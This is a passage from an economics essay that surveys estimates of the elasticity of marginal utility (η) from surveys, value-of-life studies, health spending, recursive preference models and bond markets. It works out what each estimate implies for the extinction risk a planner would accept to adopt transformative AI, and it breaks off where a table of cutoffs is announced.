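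*Risk Aversion at the Country Level* (Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo, 2014) applied the happiness method to 40,655 people in 75 countries, 52 of them developing. The data come from the 2006 Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life (0) to the best possible life (10). Estimates of η ranged from 0 to 3, with a mean of 0.98 and a median of 0.94. The average was 1.00 in developing countries and 0.92 in developed ones, so there is little sign that η changes as countries get richer.

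Gandelman and Hernández-Murillo conclude that their results support log utility. At the 10% significance level, they could reject an η of 1 in only 12 of the 75 countries, compared with 53 for an η of 2. But the samples average about 540 people per country, and in 28 countries they could not reject an η of zero. They also dropped countries for which their procedure produced no estimate. Their results are good evidence against a typical η of 2, provided that people use the ladder evenly, but are not precise enough to distinguish 1 from 1.2. Despite its title, the paper measures how satisfaction varies with income, not how people feel about risk.

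### Questions about inequality and time

Kimball and colleagues asked two versions of their question about gifts to a poorer and a richer family. The median η was 2.7 when the poorer family had the respondent's own income and 2.3 when the richer family did. People seem to favor families like their own, so the true figure is probably between the two. The estimates exclude the roughly one in ten respondents who denied that $1,000 means more to a poor family than to a rich one.

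The question is about how much difference the money would make, but some people may have answered according to what they thought was fair. About a fifth said that $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family like theirs than $15,000 would to a family with twice the income, which implies an η of at least 3.9. Even so, respondents disagreed less about inequality than about risk or time.

To measure attitudes to time, the interviewer asked people to imagine that their income and spending would double in a year. They could pay $200 for a necessary purchase now or a larger amount after the raise. Leaving impatience aside, someone with log utility would pay up to $400 later, because each dollar would then be worth half as much to them. The median η was 0.59, which implies a limit of about $300.

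This is the least reliable of the survey's estimates. To separate η from impatience, the interviewer also asked people to choose between paying $200 now and paying $210 or more in a year, with no change in income. More than 80% preferred to pay $200 now, the most extreme answer available. The survey therefore shows only that these people were not very impatient, and the estimate of η relies on statistical assumptions about exactly how impatient they were.

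The next table shows what each kind of question would imply in Jones's model with infinite consumption.

| Question | Estimate | Risk cutoff if η takes this value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% raise or a smaller cut in lifetime income, median | 12.9 | 0.1% |
| Doubling or a cut in lifetime income, median | 4.7 | 0.9% |
| Gifts to richer and poorer families, medians | 2.3 to 2.7 | 5% to 3% |
| Happiness and income, six surveys | 1.26 | 31% |
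| Happiness and income, average of 75 countries | 0.98 | any risk short of certainty |
| Paying before or after income doubles, median | 0.59 | any risk short of certainty |

*Siblings, not triplets*, by Giles Atkinson and colleagues, and the survey by Kimball and colleagues both found only weak links between attitudes to risk, inequality and time. Kimball and colleagues put the correlation between risk and inequality at about 0.3, and the 1997 study found practically none between risk and time. The differences between the questions would matter less if each measured the same attitude with a different bias, but people with a high η on one question would then have a high η on the others.

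Random errors in people's answers would weaken such correlations, but Kimball and colleagues correct for them. After the same correction, answers to their two questions about inequality have a correlation of 0.84. People's views therefore seem to be fairly consistent within each topic but to differ between topics.

Experts disagree about η as well. In 2018, Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje published a survey of more than 200 specialists in discounting. The median recommended η was 1 and the mean was 1.35. These answers combine the specialists' reading of the evidence with their ethical views about future generations, so they don't independently measure how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, an η of 1.35 justifies an extinction risk of up to 24%, while an η of 1 justifies any risk short of certainty.

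## How the value of life rises with income

The extinction models weigh money against survival, while surveys about gambles, gifts and happiness only compare amounts of money. In Jones's first model, the planner turns AI off once a year of life is worth too many years of consumption, which happens sooner when η is high. The case for caution at η = 2 in these models therefore depends on richer people valuing their lives much more highly than poorer people do, which economists can check. Most studies find a smaller difference than η = 2 implies.

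### The link to η

In dollars, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c), the utility of the year divided by the utility of one more dollar. When consumption rises by 1%, the top of this fraction rises by 1/v percent and the bottom falls by η percent. The income elasticity of the value of life, which is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%, is therefore

income elasticity = η + 1/v

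With Jones's v of 6, the elasticity should be about 1.17 at η = 1, 2.17 at η = 2 and 3.17 at η = 3. If a year of life is worth $250,000 to the average American, then to someone who consumes twice as much, it should be worth about $560,000 at η = 1, $1.1 million at η = 2 and $2.1 million at η = 3.

Since 1/v is positive whenever life is better than death, the income elasticity is an upper bound on η. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) traces this bound to a 2001 paper by Louis Eeckhoudt and Hammitt and a 2005 paper by Louis Kaplow, which state it in terms of risk aversion. The exact value of v matters little. Using the United States VSL of $8.5 million from the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* would lower v to about 5.3 and widen the gap between η and the elasticity only from 0.17 to 0.19.

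In *Taking All Men Are Created Equal Seriously*, Courard-Hauri and Lauer argue that rich people pay more for safety because they value money less, not because they value their lives more. If everyone's life has the same utility, the 1/v term disappears and η equals the income elasticity.

### Comparing people and countries

Most estimates of the VSL come from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) collected 953 such estimates from 68 studies. The income elasticity of the VSL was about 0.8 in the whole sample, 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and about 1.1 in other countries.

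The estimate for other countries has a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.25, which includes the 1.17 that log utility predicts and is far below the 2.17 that η = 2 predicts. The American estimate is much less precise, with an interval of 0.06 to 0.97 after Viscusi and Masterman correct for publication bias and allow for similarities between estimates from the same article.

Publication bias is a serious problem in this literature. The average VSL is $15.6 million in studies outside the United States and $13.0 million in American studies, even though the workers in the foreign studies earned about 30% less. A direct comparison of published VSLs would therefore suggest that poorer people value their lives more. Viscusi and Masterman attribute this pattern to researchers abroad using American figures as a guide to what is believable. They reduce the problem by comparing estimates within the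 same article.

Studies that ask people what they would pay for safety give similar results. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) estimates an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. Comparisons between people who answered the same survey often give an elasticity below 0.5. One wage study, by Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak, is an exception. It found an average elasticity of 1.4, falling from 2.2 for the lowest-paid tenth of workers to 1.2 for the highest-paid.

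Estimates of the income elasticity of the value of life in rich countries are often near 0.6. Taken literally, that figure implies an η of about 0.43 and utility with no upper bound. The value of life would then rise more slowly than consumption, so v, the ratio of the two, would fall as people got richer. In Jones's example of 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, a planner who turned the AI on would never turn it off, even though extinction would eventually be certain.

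The literal reading also has the strange implication that, with v = 6 and η = 0.43, someone who consumed nothing would still have about 70% of the average American's utility. If life with no consumption is no better than death, η has to be at least 0.83 and the income elasticity at least 1. These lower limits assume that one isoelastic curve holds down to zero consumption, which is doubtful, but they are a reason not to take 0.6 at face value. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, similarly argue that the elasticity is probably above 1 at low incomes, where people who pay for safety have to give up necessities.

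Viscusi and Masterman's projections for poor countries show how much the choice matters over a wide range of incomes. They start from a VSL of $9.6 million at the average American income of $55,980 and calculate the VSL at an income of $621, the average for low-income countries. The last column below converts their results into what someone with that lower income would pay to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death.

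| Income elasticity | VSL at an income of $621 | Payment to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | $931,000 | $93 |
| 1 | $107,000 | $11 |
| 2 | about $1,200 | 12 cents |

An elasticity of 0.52 implies that people would spend 15% of a year's income to avoid a very small risk, while an elasticity of 2 implies that a statistical life is worth only two years' income. Neither seems believable over a 90-fold range of incomes, and an elasticity near 1 gives the most reasonable figure. But there is little evidence from very poor countries to test this. Of the countries outside the United States in Viscusi and Masterman's sample, only India and Pakistan are poor. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) still has to rely on extrapolated values for its interim policy estimates, and calls for more research in low- and middle-income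 countries.

### Comparing the same country over time

Studies that follow one place as it grows richer find much higher elasticities. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated the VSL of American workers for each decade from 1940 to 1980 and found that it rose 1.5 to 2 times as fast as income in percentage terms. Surveys in the Chinese city of Chengdu in 2005 and 2016 imply an elasticity of 3. If these figures reflect only the effect of income, η is between about 1.3 and 2.8.

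Hammitt and colleagues found an even steeper rise in Taiwan. Between 1982 and 1997, the estimated VSL grew fivefold while household earnings rose by 60%, which gives an elasticity between 4.0 and 4.8. Measuring income by GDP per person, which grew faster, lowers this to between 2.4 and 3.0.

They argue that these figures are too high because workers choose their jobs. In any year, the available jobs form a curve, with more dangerous jobs paying more, and a worker's VSL is the slope of the curve at the job they choose. In Taiwan the curve shifted and became steeper, while workers moved into safer jobs. Changes in the average slope from year to year therefore reflect both changes in the jobs on offer and changes in what workers want.

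To separate the two, Hammitt and colleagues first predicted how risky a job each worker would choose, based on characteristics such as age, education and household income. They used each year's curve to calculate the worker's VSL at that risk. They then combined the workers from all 16 years and measured how VSL varied with household income, assuming that preferences had not changed. The elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91. They note that Costa and Kahn's estimate has the same weakness as the simple comparison for Taiwan.

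The correction may go too far. It assumes that in a given year, extra risk raises every worker's wage by the same percentage, so each worker's VSL is a fixed multiple of their predicted wage. Comparisons between workers in the same year would therefore tend to give an elasticity near or below 1 even if η were 2. An elasticity of 0.91 also leaves most of the increase in the VSL unexplained, since a 60% rise in income would raise it by only about 50%.

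Hammitt and colleagues suggest other causes. The workforce grew older and more experienced. New industries such as electronics were safer and offered better careers. Older, more dangerous industries may have had to raise pay to keep their workers. Part of that pay would have compensated for poor prospects rather than danger, which would make the VSL appear to rise faster than it did.

The next table subtracts 1/6 from each elasticity to get η, and gives the resulting risk cutoff in Jones's model with infinite consumption.

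| Evidence | Income elasticity | Implied η | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscusi and Masterman, United States | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.55 | any risk short of certainty |
| Viscusi and Masterman, other countries | 1.1 | 0.93 | any risk short of certainty |
| Taiwan, allowing for job choice | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.48 to 0.74 | any risk short of certainty |
| Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak | 1.4 | 1.23 | 34% |
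| Costa and Kahn | 1.5 to 2 | 1.33 to 1.83 | 25% to 9% |
| Chengdu, 2005 to 2016 | 3 | 2.83 | 2.9% |
| Taiwan, household income, no allowance for job choice | 4.0 to 4.8 | 3.83 to 4.63 | 1.4% to 0.9% |

Averaging these results would hide how much they disagree. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) argue in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life* that taking the median of widely different estimates of the VSL itself likewise creates an illusion of consensus.

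### Rising health spending

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, argue for an η above 1 from a different kind of evidence, the rise in health care's share of US spending from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. They explain the rise with an idea Jones later used in his AI model, that extra years of life keep their value as people get richer while extra consumption becomes less valuable.

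In their simplest model, lifetime utility is life expectancy times u(c), and people divide their income between health care, h, and other consumption, c. At the best division,

h/c = e × v

Here e is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. If e is constant, the ratio of health spending to other consumption should rise at the same rate as v.

This allows a rough estimate of η. The table below assumes that e was the same in 1950 and 2000, that v was 6 in 2000, and that total resources per person grew by 2.31% a year, as in Hall and Jones's data. The calculation, which is not in their paper, starts from the actual share in 2000 and works backward.

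| η | Predicted health share in 1950 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% |

The actual share of 5.2% fits an η of about 1.8. The true η would be higher if additional health spending has become less effective, as Hall and Jones expect, and lower if new treatments have made it more effective or if insurance has encouraged waste.

Many health economists attribute the rise in spending mainly to new technology. Hall and Jones reply that nobody has to use an expensive treatment just because it exists, and that companies develop such treatments partly because people want to pay for them. They also point out that health spending has grown in countries with very different insurance systems. According to NBER's *Research Summary* (2013), health spending's share of GDP has risen in every OECD country with data. American insurance is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. New technology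 could still explain much of the increase, because it spreads between countries.

Hall and Jones also estimate what it costs to save one more life through health care. For people in their early forties, the cost rose from $160,000 in 1950 to $1.9 million in 2000, adjusted for inflation. Across age groups, it rose by 4.0% to 7.8% a year. If health spending was always optimal, this cost equaled the value of a life, and the income elasticity of that value was between about 1.7 and 3.4.

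But their estimates of the cost of saving a life are below most estimates of the VSL, which suggests that Americans spent too little on health. If the shortfall was larger in 1950 than in 2000, the cost of saving a life rose faster than its value. Health spending therefore supports an η above 1 only if decisions about it were reasonably good in both years. The cost estimates also depend on an assumption that technology and higher spending caused two-thirds of the fall in deaths from causes other than accidents and homicides.

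### What could hide a high η

If η is really 2, something must lower the measured elasticity in rich countries from 2.17 to around 0.6. One possibility is error in measuring income, because people base decisions about safety on their long-run income, and a single year's wages are a poor guide to it. Aldy and Smyth, in *Heterogeneity in the Value of Life*, show that a model with several measures of income and a choice of working hours can account for much of the spread in published elasticities. But random errors would have to make up about 72% of the variation in measured income to turn 2.17 into 0.6. That might be possible within a single survey, but it is much less likely in meta-analyses of wage studies, which use each sample's average income, because averaging cancels out most individual errors.

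Selection into dangerous jobs could also lower the estimated income elasticity of VSL. Workers who worry less about death are more likely to take such jobs, and the well-paid people who take them may worry especially little. For selection to hide an η of 2, these workers' VSL would have to fall by about two-thirds, relative to that of typical people with the same income, each time income doubled.

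Mary Evans and Kerry Smith showed in 2010 that η can exceed the income elasticity if people can vary their working hours, or if work makes consumption more valuable. Someone who earns more by working longer may also need the extra money more, and so be less willing to spend it on safety. But at Chetty's upper limit for this effect, η = 2 would still imply an income elasticity of about 1.7, even if all the extra income came from longer hours.

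Some economists reject the bound because they think expected utility is too simple to describe how people feel about death. People do dread dying for reasons unrelated to lost consumption. But if this dread is equally strong at every income, it acts like a larger ū, which raises v and still leaves the elasticity above η. The objection allows a high η only if dread weakens as people get richer. It would also undermine the extinction models, whose v of 6 comes from the same VSL studies.

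Utility may also change over time in ways that no fixed curve can describe. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell infers how fast utility has grown without assuming a value for η. The VSL is the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of a dollar, and interest rates indicate how fast people expect the utility of a dollar to fall. Applied to Costa and Kahn's figures, this method implies that the utility of a young American man's life more than tripled between 1950 and 1980, even if people did not discount the future. A logarithmic curve over measured consumption gives a rise of only 29%.

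Trammell considers the gap too large to attribute to any one cause. People may have become more afraid of death or better informed about dangerous jobs, and they may have saved as a precaution against disasters that never came. Trammell favors the explanation that new products kept extra money valuable as people got richer. If so, studies over time measure the effects of new products as well as η, and growth may not keep making people more cautious. If future products raise the value of an extra dollar by a larger percentage than they raise total utility, people will pay less for safety as they get richer.

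## Which parameter governs an extinction gamble

The growth models that weigh consumption against extinction use one curvature parameter for attitudes to both risk and time. Growiec and Prettner (April 2026 version) say this of their own model and the earlier ones they build on, and leave Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate the two attitudes, to future work. With separate parameters, γ for risk and ψ for time, γ determines how much extinction risk a given gain is worth, while ψ affects how large the gain is when it arrives gradually.

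### An immediate gamble

The following example is an illustration and does not come from any of the published models. A planner can keep consumption at today's level forever, or adopt an AI that kills everyone at once with probability δ and otherwise raises consumption G-fold, immediately and forever. Today's consumption is 1. To compare the two options, the planner needs a value for death, so let extinction be as bad as living forever on some low level of consumption, d. The planner adopts the AI if its certainty equivalent is above 1:

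[δ × d^(1−γ) + (1−δ) × G^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ)) > 1

What people pay for safety determines d. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the planner would permanently give up about 0.06% of consumption to avoid a 0.01% risk of extinction. This requires

d^(1−γ) = 1 + 6(γ−1)

If G is infinite and γ is above 1, the term with G in it disappears and the risk cutoff is

δ* = 1/[1 + 6(γ−1)]

| γ | Yearly consumption as bad as death | Cutoff if consumption doubles | Cutoff if it rises 50-fold | Cutoff if it becomes unlimited |
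|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $100 | 10% | 39% | any risk short of certainty |
| 1.5 | $2,500 | 9% | 22% | 25% |
| 2 | $5,700 | 8% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | $17,900 | 3.8% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | $25,600 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

At γ = 10, doubling consumption justifies almost as much risk as making it unlimited. But the same row also implies that a life on $25,600 a year is no better than death, and most people live on less. So the isoelastic formula gives implausible results at high γ, even when γ describes only attitudes to risk.

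ψ doesn't appear in the table because the planner never has to compare one year with another. The gamble is over at once, and consumption is constant afterwards. Under Epstein–Zin preferences, a constant level of consumption has the same value whatever ψ is.

### When the gains arrive gradually

If AI raises the growth rate instead, the planner has to decide how much consumption in the distant future is worth today, which depends on ψ. With steady growth g and a discount rate r, the future is worth as much as a constant consumption of

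[1 + (1/ψ − 1) × g/r]^(1/(1/ψ − 1))

In Jones's main example, r is 2% and AI raises growth from 2% to 10%. At ψ = 1/2, the future is worth the same as constant consumption of 2 without AI and 6 with it, so faster growth is as good as an immediate tripling of consumption. The next table gives this equivalent jump for other values of ψ and the risk it justifies at each γ.

| ψ | Equivalent immediate jump | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
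|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | unlimited | any risk short of certainty | 14% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 55-fold | 40% | 14% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 1/2 | 3-fold | 15% | 10% | 4% | 1.8% |
| 1/3 | 1.9-fold | 10% | 7% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.2-fold | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

In the standard model, a planner with log utility accepts almost any risk for a large enough gain. The table shows that this willingness comes from the planner's attitude to risk, γ. A planner with a ψ of 1 and a γ of 2 has log utility over time but would accept no more than a 14% risk, however large the gain. A planner with a γ of 1 and a ψ of 1/3, roughly the pair that corrected estimates in economics journals suggest, accepts only a 10% risk because most of the gain comes late. At a γ of 5 or more, ψ hardly matters unless it is very low.

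The table assumes that the planner would give up 6% of consumption in every future year for each percentage point of extinction risk avoided. Jones applies v = 6 only to a year at today's consumption, so expected growth makes the future as a whole more valuable. His cutoffs are therefore lower, at 36% instead of 40% for log utility and 4.9% instead of 10% at η = 2. The choice between these methods matters far more when γ is high and ψ is not correspondingly low. For the median Swedish household studied by Calvet and colleagues, with a γ of 7.5 and a ψ of 0.7, the table's method gives a cutoff of 2.5%. Fixing d at today's level of consumption, as in the immediate gamble, lowers the cutoff to 0.01%, because even ordinary growth takes people so far above d that they have little more to gain. Data on the value of a statistical life come from people's decisions about small personal risks, so it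 is hard to tell from them which method is right for extinction.

### When death is better than life

An economist who wanted to study AI with separate parameters might start with a model from finance, where Epstein–Zin preferences are common. This would be a serious mistake, as Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance*, explain. If someone survives with probability π, the certainty equivalent of next year's utility is

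m = [π × V^(1−γ) + (1−π) × D^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

V is the utility of being alive and D is the utility of being dead. Studies of household finance usually leave out the term with D. This keeps the model simple, since people with twice as much money then make the same choices on twice the scale. But if γ is above 1, the term is zero only when D is infinite, so leaving it out implies that death is better than any possible life.

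For example, at γ = 2 the formula becomes m = V/π. A 10% chance of death then raises the value of the future by 11%, and a 50% chance doubles it. A planner with these preferences would adopt an AI that brought no growth and had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

The mistake is easy to miss because people in these models can't change their risk of death. It still affects the results, because more risk-averse people do more to protect against the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is an early death, they spend more while young and leave more to heirs, so that a short life is less of a loss. They also buy fewer annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives. If the worst outcome is a long life, risk aversion has the opposite effects. Bommier and colleagues argue that giving life a positive value helps explain why few people buy annuities.

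The standard model avoids the problem by adding a constant to the utility of each year of life, as Jones does with ū. The illustration above avoids it by giving death a low but finite value. The drawback is that choices then depend on how rich people are.

### The alternative with γ below 1

Cordoba and Ripoll (2017), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life*, use Epstein–Zin preferences to study health and longevity. According to Bommier and colleagues, they set γ below 1 and the utility of death at zero, so that dying is as bad as consuming nothing. The certainty equivalent is then

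m = V × π^(1/(1−γ))

which rises with the chance of survival, as it should. Cordoba and Ripoll consider it an advantage that the value of a better chance of survival depends on how good the chance already is. At γ = 5/6, for example, raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 3% of the value of certain survival, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 47%.

In an immediate extinction gamble, this form ties γ to the value of life, since v equals 1/(1−γ). A v of 6 requires a γ of exactly 5/6, and there is no way to use a higher estimate of γ from stock prices or surveys. The planner would accept an 11% risk of extinction to double consumption, 48% for a 50-fold increase and any risk short of certainty for unlimited consumption. (These figures are not in Cordoba and Ripoll's paper.)

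Bommier and colleagues find more basic faults when ψ is also below 1, as most estimates suggest. The formula for lifetime utility then puts more weight on future consumption when the person is less likely to be alive to enjoy it. Because human mortality rises steeply with age, people in the model consume almost nothing when young and save for ages they will probably never reach. Strictly speaking, the formula doesn't rank their options, because its only solution gives every plan a utility of zero.

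Under these preferences, a person may save more when they are less likely to survive to spend the savings. In a two-period example, someone has a fixed sum to spend, earns no interest and is not impatient. If γ and ψ both equal 1/2, the best plan is to save a share 1/(1+π) of the money, where π is the probability of surviving to the second period. Someone certain to survive would therefore save half, and someone with a 10% chance of surviving would save 91%.

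Cordoba and Ripoll correct for this by adding a measure of health that declines with age and makes consumption in old age less valuable. But when ψ is below 1, the correction works only if better health makes people worse off. Julien Hugonnier and colleagues instead assume that the risk of death stays small at every age. That is unrealistic for people but may be reasonable for humanity, so their model might still give extinction risk a usable value. However, a planner in their model who feared extinction next year would save more for the years after.

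### Ruling out dominated choices

The person who saves 91% would have done better to save half, whether or not they survive the first period. If they die, they would have been better off saving less, ideally nothing. If they survive, saving half would have been best. Economists call such a choice dominated, and Bommier and colleagues require that people never make one.

Epstein–Zin preferences fail this requirement unless ψ is 1 or γ equals 1/ψ. The failure affects decisions about mortality risk as well as saving. When people don't know whether they are healthy or sick, Epstein–Zin preferences can lead them to spend one amount on reducing their risk of death even though a different amount would be better in either case.

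The requirement leaves few options. In 2017, Bommier and other co-authors proved that, among recursive models of this general kind, only risk-sensitive preferences meet it and also separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced these preferences in 1995. The formula is

U_t = (1−β) × u(c_t) − (β/k) × log E[e^(−k × U_{t+1})]

The curvature of u describes people's attitude to uneven consumption over time, and k is their additional aversion to risk. As k approaches zero, the formula becomes the standard model. Adding a constant to u doesn't affect how people rank risky levels of consumption, so an economist can set the utility of death at zero and choose the constant to match what people pay for safety, as in Jones's model.

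These preferences give similar results for the immediate gamble. Suppose ψ is 1/2, v is 6 and a successful AI makes consumption unlimited. With k = 0, the cutoff is 14%, as before. With k = 5, the planner's aversion to small gambles over permanent consumption is 7, and the cutoff is 3.2%. Epstein–Zin preferences with a γ of 7 give 2.7%. So the conclusion that risk aversion limits the acceptable gamble doesn't depend on the faults of the Epstein–Zin formula.

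The parameter *k* can also represent a concern for robustness, which means choosing plans that still work reasonably well if one's model of the world is wrong. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) notes that stronger risk aversion in these models is identical to a greater concern for robustness. Nobody can measure the probability that AI causes extinction, so a planner might well use a high *k* for robustness even if people's choices about known risks implied a low one.

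### Two planners who look the same until collapse is possible

Risk-sensitive preferences allow two planners to behave alike in normal times and disagree completely about a catastrophe. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, show this with a model of climate change in which pollution raises the yearly risk of a permanent collapse. They compare two extreme cases. An additive planner is impatient and discounts each year's utility at a rate θ (theta). A multiplicative planner isn't impatient but dislikes risk to the total utility, S, that people enjoy before the collapse, and maximizes the expected value of

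[1 − e^(−ε × S)]/ε

Here ε (epsilon) measures aversion to risk over the whole future. With constant utility and no impatience, an additive planner would be indifferent between a guaranteed future of 100 years and a coin flip between no future and 200 years, while the multiplicative planner would prefer the guaranteed 100 years.

The multiplicative planner also wants to consume early, in case collapse comes soon. With constant consumption and a constant yearly collapse risk μ, the discount rate is μ + θ for the additive planner and μ + ε × u for the multiplicative one. If θ equals ε × u, the two planners reach the same long-run interest rate, capital stock and consumption. In the simulations, they also respond almost identically to a 5% rise in productivity.

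Yet the two planners put very different values on preventing a collapse. The additive planner values the future as if it lasted 1/(μ + θ) years, and the multiplicative planner as if it lasted 1/μ years. With the study's θ of 1.5% and a background risk μ of 0.001% a year, these come to 67 and 100,000 years.

In the simulations, the planners can lower the risk by using cleaner but less productive technology. When pollution adds only a small risk, the additive planner barely reduces emissions, while the multiplicative planner keeps greenhouse gases below twice their pre-industrial level. The additive planner does about as much only when the added risk is 100 times larger.

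The factor of 100 depends on the inputs. It comes from simulations in which collapse reduces consumption by 85%, although the planners also disagree when consumption falls to almost nothing. When Bommier, Lanz and Zuber lower θ to 0.1% and adjust ε to match, the two planners choose nearly the same policies, mostly because the additive planner becomes more cautious. Much of the original gap therefore reflects how little an impatient planner cares about the distant future.

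The same comparison applies to AI, although the study doesn't make it. Suppose both planners have an η of 2, a v of 6 and constant consumption, and can gamble once on an AI that will either cause extinction or make consumption unlimited. Before the gamble, both planners would set the same interest rate.

| Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Cutoff, additive planner | Cutoff, multiplicative planner |
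|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 14% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 5.7% |

In a very safe world, the multiplicative planner already expects such a long future that unlimited consumption adds almost nothing, even with log utility. At a background risk of 0.001%, this planner would accept at most a 0.07% risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption, whereas an additive planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction. The planners disagree less in a dangerous world, where the future is likely to be short anyway.

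In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) describe how a greater threat of extinction makes people less willing to invest in a future they may not have, including in preventing extinction. In their additive framework, births can make up for individual deaths, but nothing makes up for extinction, so extinction risk always raises the discount rate. The multiplicative planner has the same problem. Under the formulas above, raising the background risk from 0.001% to 1% shortens the effective future from 67 to 40 years for the additive planner, and from 100,000 to 100 years for the multiplicative one. At the higher risk, the multiplicative planner still values prevention more, but only 2.5 times as much.

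Whether a planner should dislike this kind of risk is partly an ethical question. A planner who is averse to risk over the whole future would rather lose some number of generations for sure than take a gamble with the same expected loss. This aversion would justify the common view, which Jones's model can't represent, that a one-in-ten chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. The economist Marc Fleurbaey has argued for the opposite preference, because a planner may dislike outcomes in which some people die and others live, and extinction treats everyone equally. Many people would find it hard to accept this as a reason to prefer the risk of extinction, but market data cannot refute it.

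### What markets can't reveal

An economist could not tell which of these planners ran an economy by observing its interest rates, saving and growth. The same difficulty arises with Epstein–Zin preferences. *An Irrelevance Theorem for Risk Aversion and Time-Varying Risk* (2026) shows that in a common type of growth model, solved with a linear approximation, γ has no effect on how the economy responds to ordinary shocks. Data on these responses can therefore help estimate ψ but not γ. Stock prices do depend on γ, but only through risks that investors survive.

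Prices that react to news about AI don't solve the problem either. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

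In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, one explanation for the fall in yields is that investors came to see extreme outcomes as less likely, by about 0.1 percentage points a year for the average release. These outcomes include both human extinction and a world of unlimited consumption. A bond's payment is worthless if everyone is dead or already has all they could want. A higher chance of either outcome makes investors less willing to save and raises yields, so the fall in yields doesn't show which one investors came to see as less likely. Lower expected growth could also explain the fall, as could AI gains going to wealthy people who save much of their income.

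Even if economists could isolate the market's estimate of extinction risk, bond yields would not show how much investors would give up to avoid it, because no asset can compensate its owner for extinction. Two investors who agree about the probability of extinction and about everything that happens if humanity survives would pay the same price for a bond, even if one considers extinction a hundred times worse than the other does.

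## What the pooled estimates imply, and how far they can be stretched

No single method gives a fully trustworthy η, so some economists average the results of many studies. The broadest such average for the United States and Britain comes from a meta-analysis of 1,711 estimates in 158 studies. Its mean η is 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. In Jones's model with infinite consumption, an η of 1.61 gives a risk cutoff of 13%.

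### What went into the average

About 140 of the 158 studies infer η from how people's saving responds to interest rates, and their mean estimate is 1.7. Eleven studies of household demand have a mean estimate of 1.2. The other seven use methods such as tax schedules, insurance purchases and happiness surveys. The pooled figure therefore mostly reflects the saving studies and has the same problems, including weak instruments and households that cannot borrow.

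The gap between older and newer studies is larger, with a mean of 1.9 in older studies and 1.1 in those published since about 2000. That difference moves the risk cutoff from 8% to 57%. The mean is 1.7 for the United States and 1.3 for Britain. When the researchers compared all these characteristics at once, none made a statistically significant difference, and they took this as support for using a single value. But with so few studies outside the saving literature, their comparison could easily have missed a real difference between methods.

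The confidence interval is surprisingly narrow given how much the estimates vary. Among the saving estimates, 14% are negative and 26% are above 5. These have little effect on the mean because the meta-analysis gives more weight to precise estimates. Most saving studies estimate ψ, and converting their results into η = 1/ψ produces large standard errors when ψ is near zero. Suppose two studies estimate ψ with a standard error of 0.1, and one finds a ψ of 1 and the other a ψ of 0.1. With the usual conversion, the first becomes an η of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, and the second an η of 10 with a standard error of 10. The first then gets 10,000 times the weight of the second, although both measured ψ equally precisely, and the weighted mean is almost exactly 1. Averaging ψ first would give an η of 1.8.

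This weighting favors low values of η. It probably helps explain why the pooled figure is so far below the η of 3 implied by Havranek's best guess for ψ, even though that guess draws on largely the same literature. It also explains why dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates did not change the mean.

Publication bias is the other main reason for the gap. Havranek found that it had raised the average published ψ by about 0.5, and Elminejad and colleagues found that it had exaggerated estimates of γ sevenfold. The paper behind the pooled figure considers a strong bias improbable, because 55% of the saving estimates are statistically insignificant and many have implausible values, so such results do get published. It also calculates that moving the mean to the edge of its interval would take about 100 missing studies, all with an η of 4 or all with an η of −1.

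These arguments are weaker than Havranek's test, which checks whether imprecise studies report systematically larger values. Journals can publish many insignificant results and still leave out many more. If ψ were close to zero, imprecise studies should give negative estimates nearly half the time, not 14% of the time. The missing estimates would mostly be low values of ψ, so the true η is more likely to be above 1.61 than below it, at least for saving behavior.

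### Cutoffs at the pooled estimate

With Jones's baseline values, the cutoff for immediate infinite consumption simplifies to

δ* = 1/[η × (6η − 5)]

The next table applies his formulas to the pooled estimate and the two ends of its interval. These calculations are new and do not appear in his paper.

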